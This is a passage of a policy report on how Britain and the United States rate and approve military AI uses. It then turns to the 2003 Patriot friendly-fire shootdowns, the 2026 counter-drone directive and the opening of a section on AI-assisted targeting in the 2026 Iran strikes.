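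Courts can overrule the lawyers only if someone who knows about the programme can sue. Congress can pass a law or ask questions, and suppliers are among the few witnesses outside the government who might have answers. An executive order Trump issued on 20 November made it harder for Congress to hear from them. According to Crowell & Moring, the order requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

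## Sorting uses by risk in Britain and the United States

A supplier's contract sets the same limits for everyone who uses a model, but the harm a mistake can do depends on the task. A model that summarises reports on fuel and tyres could also rank people for investigation or propose targets. Each use of AI in a mission therefore has its own risk profile, a rating of how likely and how serious its failures are, which determines the checks it needs. Britain rates each project individually, while the United States listed risky kinds of use until Trump revoked the list in June 2026.

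### Britain's five ratings

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover AI in weapons, headquarters and personnel offices from the start of a project. They exclude public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when staff use them to produce low-risk material.

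The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasoned that compliance depends on how a system is designed, not on what it does. Each project must instead be rated on how likely it is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers "by exception" |
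| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

A project can therefore go to a minister even if its cost alone would not require it. The ministry also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these to its AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

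A team must repeat the assessment when a change to the project may have altered its risk. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, users must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This is a cautious default, but the ministry also requires users to stop the system "in a safe manner", because switching off software that is steering a vehicle could cause an accident.

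The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains when a project's safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose software proposes targets, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and an officer checks each one. If the officer catches nine errors in ten, as the team assumes, 0.5 per cent of the proposals will be wrong after the check. If automation bias means the officer catches only one in ten, 4.5 per cent will be wrong. The remaining risk is nine times what the team assumed, and the project may have gone to the wrong level for approval.

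Outsiders can't check where the ministry draws the line between a major and a severe risk. The risk assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams.

### The senior officers

Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have one, including the Army, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers make sure their organisation has rules, training and an escalation chain for AI risks. Every year each organisation sends the second permanent secretary a statement of compliance, which it must support with evidence an auditor could check.

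When developers pass software to a fighting unit, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If the software is foreign, the officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy. That could be hard to establish for an American language model whose maker keeps its training data secret.

The officers do not test or certify systems. The ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", so an officer who has not examined any of the Army's targeting software can still truthfully report that the Army has a process for rating it. Project leaders must tell the officer about work of "medium or high risk", terms that do not match the five ratings. A team that wrongly rates its project as minor might never tell the officer about it.

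### An argument that others can attack

JSP 936 also requires teams to include the particular dangers of AI in a system's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the truck-flagging software, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to point out launchers to a trained officer in daylight video of the desert. The team would have to support several smaller claims:

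- The software makes few enough errors on these roads and in this weather. The evidence would be trials on images that a separate team had collected and the developers had never used.
- It gives a warning in conditions it was not built for. Testers would show it snow, smoke and camouflage.
- The officer catches most of the remaining errors. The team would need trials with tired and busy officers, not only with fresh ones.

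A critic can challenge each claim separately. If the army moves the software to a town, the evidence for the first claim no longer applies even though the model is the same, which would not be obvious from a single test score.

The ministry accepts that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so it relies heavily on tests of overall performance. A team may also argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces, but this standard is sensible only if the AI's errors and the people's errors are equally serious. If analysts and software both misidentify 4 per cent of vehicles, but most of the vehicles the software misidentifies are ambulances, the software is more dangerous. The ministry forbids the use of AI where the uncertainty is too great.

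American defence researchers have proposed something similar. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) organises the evidence for a system around explicit "assurance claims" and proposes that teams maintain the argument while the system is in use. Ongoing maintenance would suit language models because suppliers update them often.

The argument in an assurance case is hard to judge. Researchers and other specialists who discussed using these cases for certification struggled to find objective criteria for an acceptable one, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but for that they need to know both safety engineering and data science. A team that writes its own case can also leave out the claim it is least able to support.

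### The American list of 2024

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024), which accompanied NSM-25, sorted uses by kind. It banned nine uses of AI on national security systems and required extra checks for others.

Some of the bans were absolute. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Others were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could also issue an intelligence report based solely on AI if it warned readers.

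A use was "high-impact" if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety, among other things. The White House listed activities it presumed to be high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about that person's liberty. Decisions about federal staff, such as hiring and promotion, were a separate category with extra safeguards, including telling employees when AI had informed a decision against them. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern weapons.

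Before an agency could begin or continue a high-impact use, it had to:

- assess the data, benefits and risks, and give up the use if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks
- test the system in a realistic setting
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, "to the extent practicable"
- train operators and guard against automation bias and unlawful discrimination
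- decide who was accountable, and set up an escalation chain and protected ways to report misuse

Agencies also had to keep monitoring the system and review its use periodically.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Each year the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to publish how many waivers they had granted, but there is no such public count for the autonomous weapons waiver.

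Agencies sent the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Oversight officials wrote a separate annual report and had to publish as much of it as secrecy allowed. The minimum practices became binding in late April 2025, 180 days after the framework came out, so they were in force for little more than a year.

### The replacement due in September

Trump's June memorandum revoked the framework and left its replacement to the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a White House deadline of 3 September 2026. A week after signing the memorandum, Trump reorganised cybersecurity policy for national security systems, including the committee's work, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

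No public version of the AI policy had appeared by early December. The committee may have issued it in secret or missed the deadline. There has been no public government-wide list of risky uses for these systems since June. The law, the weapons directive and each agency's own rules still apply. Agencies may still be following rules they wrote under the old framework, because Trump told them to update them once the new guidance came out.

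In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in Trump's June directives. That description fits the new controls on suppliers better than it fits the treatment of risky uses, because the old checks on those uses ended before any public replacement existed.

The best clue to the new policy is OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which governs AI at civilian agencies and on the Pentagon's ordinary business systems. Trump told officials to make the new policy consistent with such rules to the extent appropriate. The memorandum treats a use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

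If the committee copied these rules, it would restore much of the 2024 procedure but not the list of bans, because M-25-21 has no such list. The right of appeal would also be hard to transfer, because people whom a model has moved up a secret list of suspects usually don't know it, unlike people who are refused a benefit.

### One model in three missions

NSM-25 anticipated that one shared AI system might take over work that agencies had given to many single-purpose tools (White House, 2024). Suppose a headquarters uses one language model on a secret network for three jobs. The table gives the likely result under each set of rules. The British ratings are estimates because the ministry's criteria are not public. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems and is included only for comparison.

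| Use | Britain, JSP 936 | US framework of 2024 | M-25-21, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising logistics reports | Minor or moderate, so the service approves it | Normally no compulsory extra checks | Normally not high-impact |
| Ranking intelligence leads on people | Major or severe, so approval comes from outside the service | Presumed high-impact if the ranking classifies people as threats | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for action against someone |
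| Proposing strike targets | Severe or critical, so the second permanent secretary or a minister approves it | High-impact if the proposal is a principal basis for the strike | High-impact on the same condition |

The summaries get the lightest checks everywhere, but in the United States the rules that apply to them depend on the network. By law, a routine logistics application is generally not a national security system unless it qualifies for another reason, such as holding classified information. On an unclassified business network, the summaries would come under M-25-21. If the headquarters moved the same work to its secret network, it would no longer be possible to tell from the public rules whether it needed an assessment.

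The ratings for intelligence leads differ most, because they depend heavily on what "classifying" a person means. Suppose the model ranks 10,000 people, ten of whom are dangerous, and analysts have time to investigate the top 200. If nine of the dangerous people are among them, the analysts will investigate 191 harmless people and miss the tenth dangerous one. The model determines who gets investigated, though an agency could argue that it classifies nobody because an analyst makes every decision. The British method handles this better, because the team has to ask how much harm the ranking could do, whatever the agency calls it. The American framework banned the use outright if the model ranked people solely by their lawful speech or associations.

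Under the American list, a proposal to strike a suspected terrorist was presumed high-impact because it classified a person as a threat. The list did not include a proposal to strike a rocket launcher, even though that strike could also kill bystanders, so officials had to recognise that it met the general definition. The framework mattered for such proposals because directive 3000.09 does not always cover standalone targeting software. Britain puts this software in a special category because it contributes to an attack.

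The calculation from the opening section shows why the same model needs different checks for different jobs. Suppose it is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each job, a reviewer catches half of its errors, and reviewing one answer, including the delay, is equivalent to a loss of 3. If a bad logistics summary causes a loss of 10, the expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25, so checking every summary is not worthwhile. If wrongly investigating someone causes a loss of 1,000, the benefit is 25. For a wrong strike with a loss of 100,000, it is 2,500, so the headquarters could justify a second reviewer or a long delay.

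The error rate would probably differ between the jobs too. A test on fuel reports doesn't show how often the model confuses two people with the same name. JSP 936 therefore requires whoever is responsible for the risk to have enough information about a model's assumptions and known weaknesses before reusing it.

### Projects that rate themselves

In both countries, the people who want to use a system help to decide how closely others will examine it. A low rating saves them time and keeps the project away from the officials most likely to dispute the rating. The United States required an outside evaluation only after an agency had classed a use as high-impact. In Britain, JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large projects and those with significant ethical risk but does not require it, because the wording is "should" rather than "must".

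A civilian example shows how much the wording matters. In August 2026 the US government's personnel agency advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be right if a manager reads every application, but if the manager reads only those the software recommends, the software has in effect rejected the others. The 2024 framework, which covered national security systems, would have applied its staff safeguards to systems that "significantly influence" hiring decisions, a broader test than being a principal basis for them.

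Sending every project to a minister would be slow and would leave less time for the dangerous ones. Having outsiders check a random sample of the low ratings would take less work. If ten of 200 low-rated projects deserved a higher rating, a thorough check of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Teams would also know that outsiders might examine their project even if it was rated low.

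### Categories that go out of date

Lists are quick to use and hard to argue with, but they go out of date. In December 2025, officials at the British Ministry of Defence asked the ministry's outside ethics panel how to update their AI policy. Panel members wanted the policy to cover AI agents and cybersecurity, but recognised that any list of risks would soon be outdated (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). The American framework allowed department heads to add categories, and its general definition could cover uses that nobody had foreseen, but only if someone noticed that a new use fitted the definition.

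Rating each project separately avoids some of this problem but can miss the combined risk of several tools. The panel warned that AI used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. Suppose ten tools help to prepare a strike, for instance by translating a message or summarising a supply report, and each introduces an unnoticed error 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, yet each tool could correctly be rated minor.

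JSP 936 tells teams to consider how connected systems might fail together. The panel suggested that future doctrine could also cover how to track which AI systems had informed each smaller step and how people had checked them. An officer reviewing a target could then see, for example, that the word "warehouse" came from an unchecked machine translation.

### Ratings and real checks

The British Ministry of Defence described JSP 936, its rules for AI, as an "ideal end state" because many of the tools for following them did not yet exist. It told teams that could not comply to understand the risk and plan how they would do so. In May 2024, months before it published the rules, the ministry had discussed early attempts by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency to put them into practice. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free"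 and call for money for training, skills and technical assurance.

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence still considered its work to be at a "formative stage". In their statements, the senior officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the main problem. More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, but the ministry reported difficulty turning its general policy into instructions for particular uses. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon sees as an indication of how the ministry expects teams to design AI and provide evidence for it in practice.

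The technology trade association techUK (2026) also found that governance, including JSP 936, was developing more slowly than the military's use of AI. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no newer public version had been found by early December.

Independent evidence is scarce. A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023, before JSP 936 came out, and a later House of Commons inquiry focused on the military's AI capacity and expertise. There is no known public audit of the ratings. In its 2025 report, the ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity in each organisation, but it does not give the number of projects at each rating or the number sent to ministers. It also gives no example of a project that officials stopped or redesigned because of its rating, which would be better evidence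 than a complete set of annual statements.

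## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and today's counter-drone rules

The crew of a Patriot battery, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The crews had almost no time to escalate hard cases, so much of the outcome depended on earlier choices by commanders, engineers and trainers.

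### How a battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch screens. When the radar picks up an object, the computer builds a track of its movement. It compares the track's flight profile with programmed criteria, then shows a symbol for what the object appears to be. The symbol may stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

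The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the right code.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until a soldier authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it, so a human is only on the loop. The crew can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode. If the soldiers are distracted or confused, Patriot holds fire by default only in semi-automatic mode; in automatic mode it fires.

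In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traced its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought the mode suited Safeguard, which would have operated in nearly empty surroundings during a war in which almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its software was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

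That changed after 1991, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997, online copy 2016) told units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because operators had so little time to decide.

### Orders given before the target appears

Higher commanders also decide in advance what a crew should do about aircraft. They do this with three weapons control orders:

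| Order | An aircraft the crew cannot identify | An aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Do not fire without a specific order |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Fire |
| Weapons free | Fire | Fire |

Each order is a default for when there is no time to ask. "Hold" and "tight" protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, while "free" protects it only if the crew can tell that it is friendly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), every weapons control procedure includes a unit's right to defend itself. Even under "hold", a crew may therefore fire at something that seems to be attacking it.

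In 2003 Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Riggs (2004), a reporter who had accompanied a Patriot unit, wrote in *Blue On Blue* that the batteries were on "weapons free" and that a battalion could launch without higher approval.

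The rules meant to protect aircraft therefore no longer helped a jet's crew once the software had labelled the jet as a missile. The exemption of some supervised defensive weapons from the Pentagon's senior review, described earlier, relies on a similar distinction between types of target, since those weapons may select only materiel.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

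The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. One was the criteria the Patriot software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based them on such missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have. These would have made the software more likely to miss an unexpected weapon, but they would have suited airspace full of friendly jets.

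The Patriot crew had few ways to check the symbol. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted IFF signals, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

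The crew had the best chance to prevent the shootdown. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board put the time available at about one minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds, though they may have started counting at different points. Either way, the crew did not know that waiting was safe, and a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people nearby.

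American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. They found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British finding is more useful because the next crew would have worked under the same rules.

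### The F-16

The following day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

In the F-16 incident, the key warning was in the cockpit. An expert suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the radar was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board also wrote that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy system. How the battery's computer classified the F-16 is not public.

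Pilots had one way to check whether the radar tracking them was friendly. When a Patriot locked on to their aircraft, some called the airborne control planes and asked them to have the battery break the lock, according to an account quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. While they waited, they also turned sharply and dropped chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. If the radar was Iraqi, a pilot who waited too long for an answer could die.

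The Patriot crew might have released the lock, but they may not have been at their screens. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the software was running without even a human on the loop. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, opened an investigation, but no public findings are known.

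### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thought commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Standby added a check, but it was badly designed because making a launcher ready also allowed it to fire.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The battalion's command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made the other units more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary.

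According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missiles destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch. Riggs's sources support Hawley's version, in which nobody deliberately decided to fire.

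The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each radar misidentifies a jet as a missile once in 1,000 times and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million times. But if the same interference affects both radars, or the same software misclassifies the same flight path, the chance that both are wrong could be close to one in 1,000. Confirmation from another Patriot was therefore much weaker evidence than confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

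The crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed. Riggs's sources said the interceptors launched before anyone had looked at it. About 100 miles further back, another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data despite orders to launch, and held their fire. If the account is right, the check worked when officers had time to make it.

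It is still unclear what the crew had been tracking. According to Central Command's summary, they mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believed that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor, which has its own radar for the final approach, found the F/A-18 while searching for a missile. If he is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the crew were not checking his aircraft's identity. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, which makes the question hard to settle.

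An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the officer had only seconds and had followed Army training. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Before the war, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines, according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites. Those units could have learned of the false tracks from a shared incident repository, like the one senators have proposed for autonomous weapons.

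### Crews who had learned to trust the software

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights and crews engaged nine ballistic missiles.

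If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false missile warnings over 41,000 flights. With only nine real missiles, nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would have been wrong. Operators could be reasonable to trust the software without question at that error rate, but reckless to do so when nearly a third of its warnings are wrong.

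The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the British board listed this training as another cause of the Tornado's loss. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

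Hawley argued that supervision alone was not enough, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and they lose practice while the machine does the work. He wanted crews to train on difficult cases in which the software was wrong, so that they would learn when to doubt it. He also wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

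The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers how to question the computer's labels, but it did not make the courses much longer. During a 2006 test of new software meant to fix the problems, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and some of the conditions behind the wartime errors came back. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes the Pentagon's chief tester, who found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Crew members needed several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army often moved them before then.

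### What the restrictions cost

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission. Hawley judged that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight".

Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Iraq launched no more missiles that they needed to stop, so the restriction led to no deaths, but nobody could have known this beforehand. If the restriction had applied from the start of the war, crews would have needed permission for each of the nine missiles they engaged, and some might have got through. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

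Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Commanders had tried to get the same control with the standby setting, but that left the risk that an order to get ready would launch a missile. The Army also tested a new battalion-level coordination centre with a fuller view of the airspace, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two soldiers in a van. Its designers had to show that the centre's decisions would be fast enough as well as more accurate.

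### Twenty-five seconds

Permission is so hard to get because there is little time to ask for it. Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km from the base it is attacking, and the missile is moving at 600 metres per second. It will arrive in 30,000 ÷ 600 = 50 seconds. If the computer needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the target, 25 seconds remain for all human decisions combined.

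A soldier might spend five seconds on the symbol and the IFF result, five on the target's speed and five on describing it to the battalion. If the battalion's officer then takes ten seconds to look and answer, no time is left to consult a second headquarters or repeat a message that someone did not hear. If five missiles arrive together, there are five seconds for each.

The table keeps the same 10 and 15 seconds and changes the target.

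| Target | Time until it arrives | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 600 m/s, seen at 30 km | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Missile at 600 m/s, seen at 20 km | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Missile at 1,200 m/s, seen at 30 km | 25 seconds | None |
| Small drone at 40 m/s, seen at 2 km | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |

A slow drone may leave no more time to respond than a fast missile, because it is small and radar may not detect it until it is close.

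Adding another 20-second approval requires the radar to detect the 600 m/s missile 12 km further away. Better sensors and data links can therefore give people more time to judge, which is one reason the Defense Science Board wanted batteries to share more information. Removing the need for consent also adds time. Someone who must approve the launch has 25 seconds, but someone who only has to stop a mistake has up to 40, because they can still intervene while the interceptor is in flight. However, the system will then fire if that person does nothing.

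### Approval moves earlier

Commanders can decide beforehand what a crew may attack, where and when, even if the crew cannot ask them during those 25 seconds. As with any default, they have to choose before they know which target will appear.

Commanders can set engagement rules by area, time or type of target. A base defence zone, for example, covers the airspace around an air base within range of its short-range weapons, and has set procedures for entering, leaving and using IFF. Aircraft that follow these procedures should be safe, and the air defence crew has more reason to suspect those that don't. The Defense Science Board similarly proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. Commanders can also order "weapons tight" for the hour when friendly bombers return, or let the system engage ballistic missiles automatically but require consent for anything else.

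Commanders delegate authority down the chain of command for the same reason. In an American campaign, the area air defence commander may delegate the power to identify and engage targets to regional or sector commanders. The Air Force's guidance recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement allow. Authority to defend a base against small drones often goes to the individual services.

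Approval in advance works only if its assumptions are still true when the target appears. The Tornado's crew followed the published height and speed for returning to base, but the planners had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. The procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder was useless to a crew who did not know that theirs had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF signal with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning of every kind of transponder failure. Both steps would check whether the transponder was working while there was still time to act on the result.

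Friendly aircraft are still at risk. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, citing the Navy's findings, reports that the ship had operated with its carrier strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's strikes. Investigators also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who challenge a doubtful identification. A volley of Houthi drones and cruise missiles had come earlier than expected and put more pressure on the crew, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

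New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* describes a more recent case involving three F-15s. It leaves open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery fired, and adds that software looking for ballistic missiles should not easily mistake an F-15 for one. The 2003 shootdowns show that such a mistake is possible, but they are not evidence that it happened in Kuwait.

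### The counter-drone directive of 2026

Hegseth's counter-drone directive deals with a different delay, the months that it can take to get a weapon approved and delivered to a base. The five-page memorandum is dated 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. It shortens or speeds up several gates, as described by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*:

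- **Network approval.** Officials must set up a single process for the whole department that cuts the time for an ATO from months to days or weeks. It covers only systems that have already been tested and validated.
- **Radio spectrum.** The chief information officer has 30 days to review how organisations request frequencies and to recommend ways to speed up approval.
- **Weapon safety.** A joint counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that reviewers can reuse earlier work.

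Officials must also treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the "corrected copy", dated 5 November, requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. They can still refuse a request, but they must now explain the refusal to the task force, whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use.

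Under the correction, completed legal reviews also now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. Hegseth removed a line that promised to coordinate a "fielding review" with that deputy's help. According to a footnote, the changes remove references to the deputy, so the deletion does not show that he abolished fielding reviews, though it is now less clear who coordinates them.

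Vincent's accounts describe no change in who may fire at a drone. Under Air Force guidance, a base commander with delegated authority may do it. Abroad, the commander normally follows rules set by the area air defence commander. Inside the United States, the authority comes from federal law or the military's standing rules for the use of force, unless a war plan or national order is in effect.

Domestic airspace also has a civilian safeguard, because only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can establish the prohibited or restricted areas that work like a base defence zone. It created such areas over submarine bases in Georgia and Washington state, partly to reduce low flights and make suspicious aircraft easier to spot. Civilian pilots can find these areas on a chart, but they might not learn of a base commander's temporary decision in time. In November, DefenseScoop reported that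 federal agencies had agreed to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety.

Hegseth has a good case for speeding up some of the paperwork. A tested jammer gives a base no protection while the base waits six months for permission to use it. Reusing a sound hazard assessment saves time without removing the check.

The checks before a system is fielded matter more when its operators will have only seconds to act. A jammer could disrupt the navigation signals of an airliner near the base, and a missile that misses a drone could do harm where it lands. A soldier with 25 seconds cannot investigate either danger, so a reviewer has to do it beforehand. Reviewers under pressure to avoid recording a delay could accept an assessment made for a desert base as valid for one beside a city airport.

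The task force could reduce that pressure by recording mistaken engagements and near misses as carefully as it records delays. Vincent mentions only a record of delays and denials. If commanders hear every week that a jammer was late but never that a crew almost shot at a medical helicopter, they will probably conclude that the reviews are too strict.

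## AI-assisted targeting: Maven and the strikes on Iran in 2026

Planners can spend years preparing to bomb a building, far longer than the seconds an air defence crew has to judge a target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Evidence since then points to old information about the site and to warnings that commanders bypassed, though many people soon blamed the AI that American forces were using to help plan their strikes.

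### How a building becomes a target

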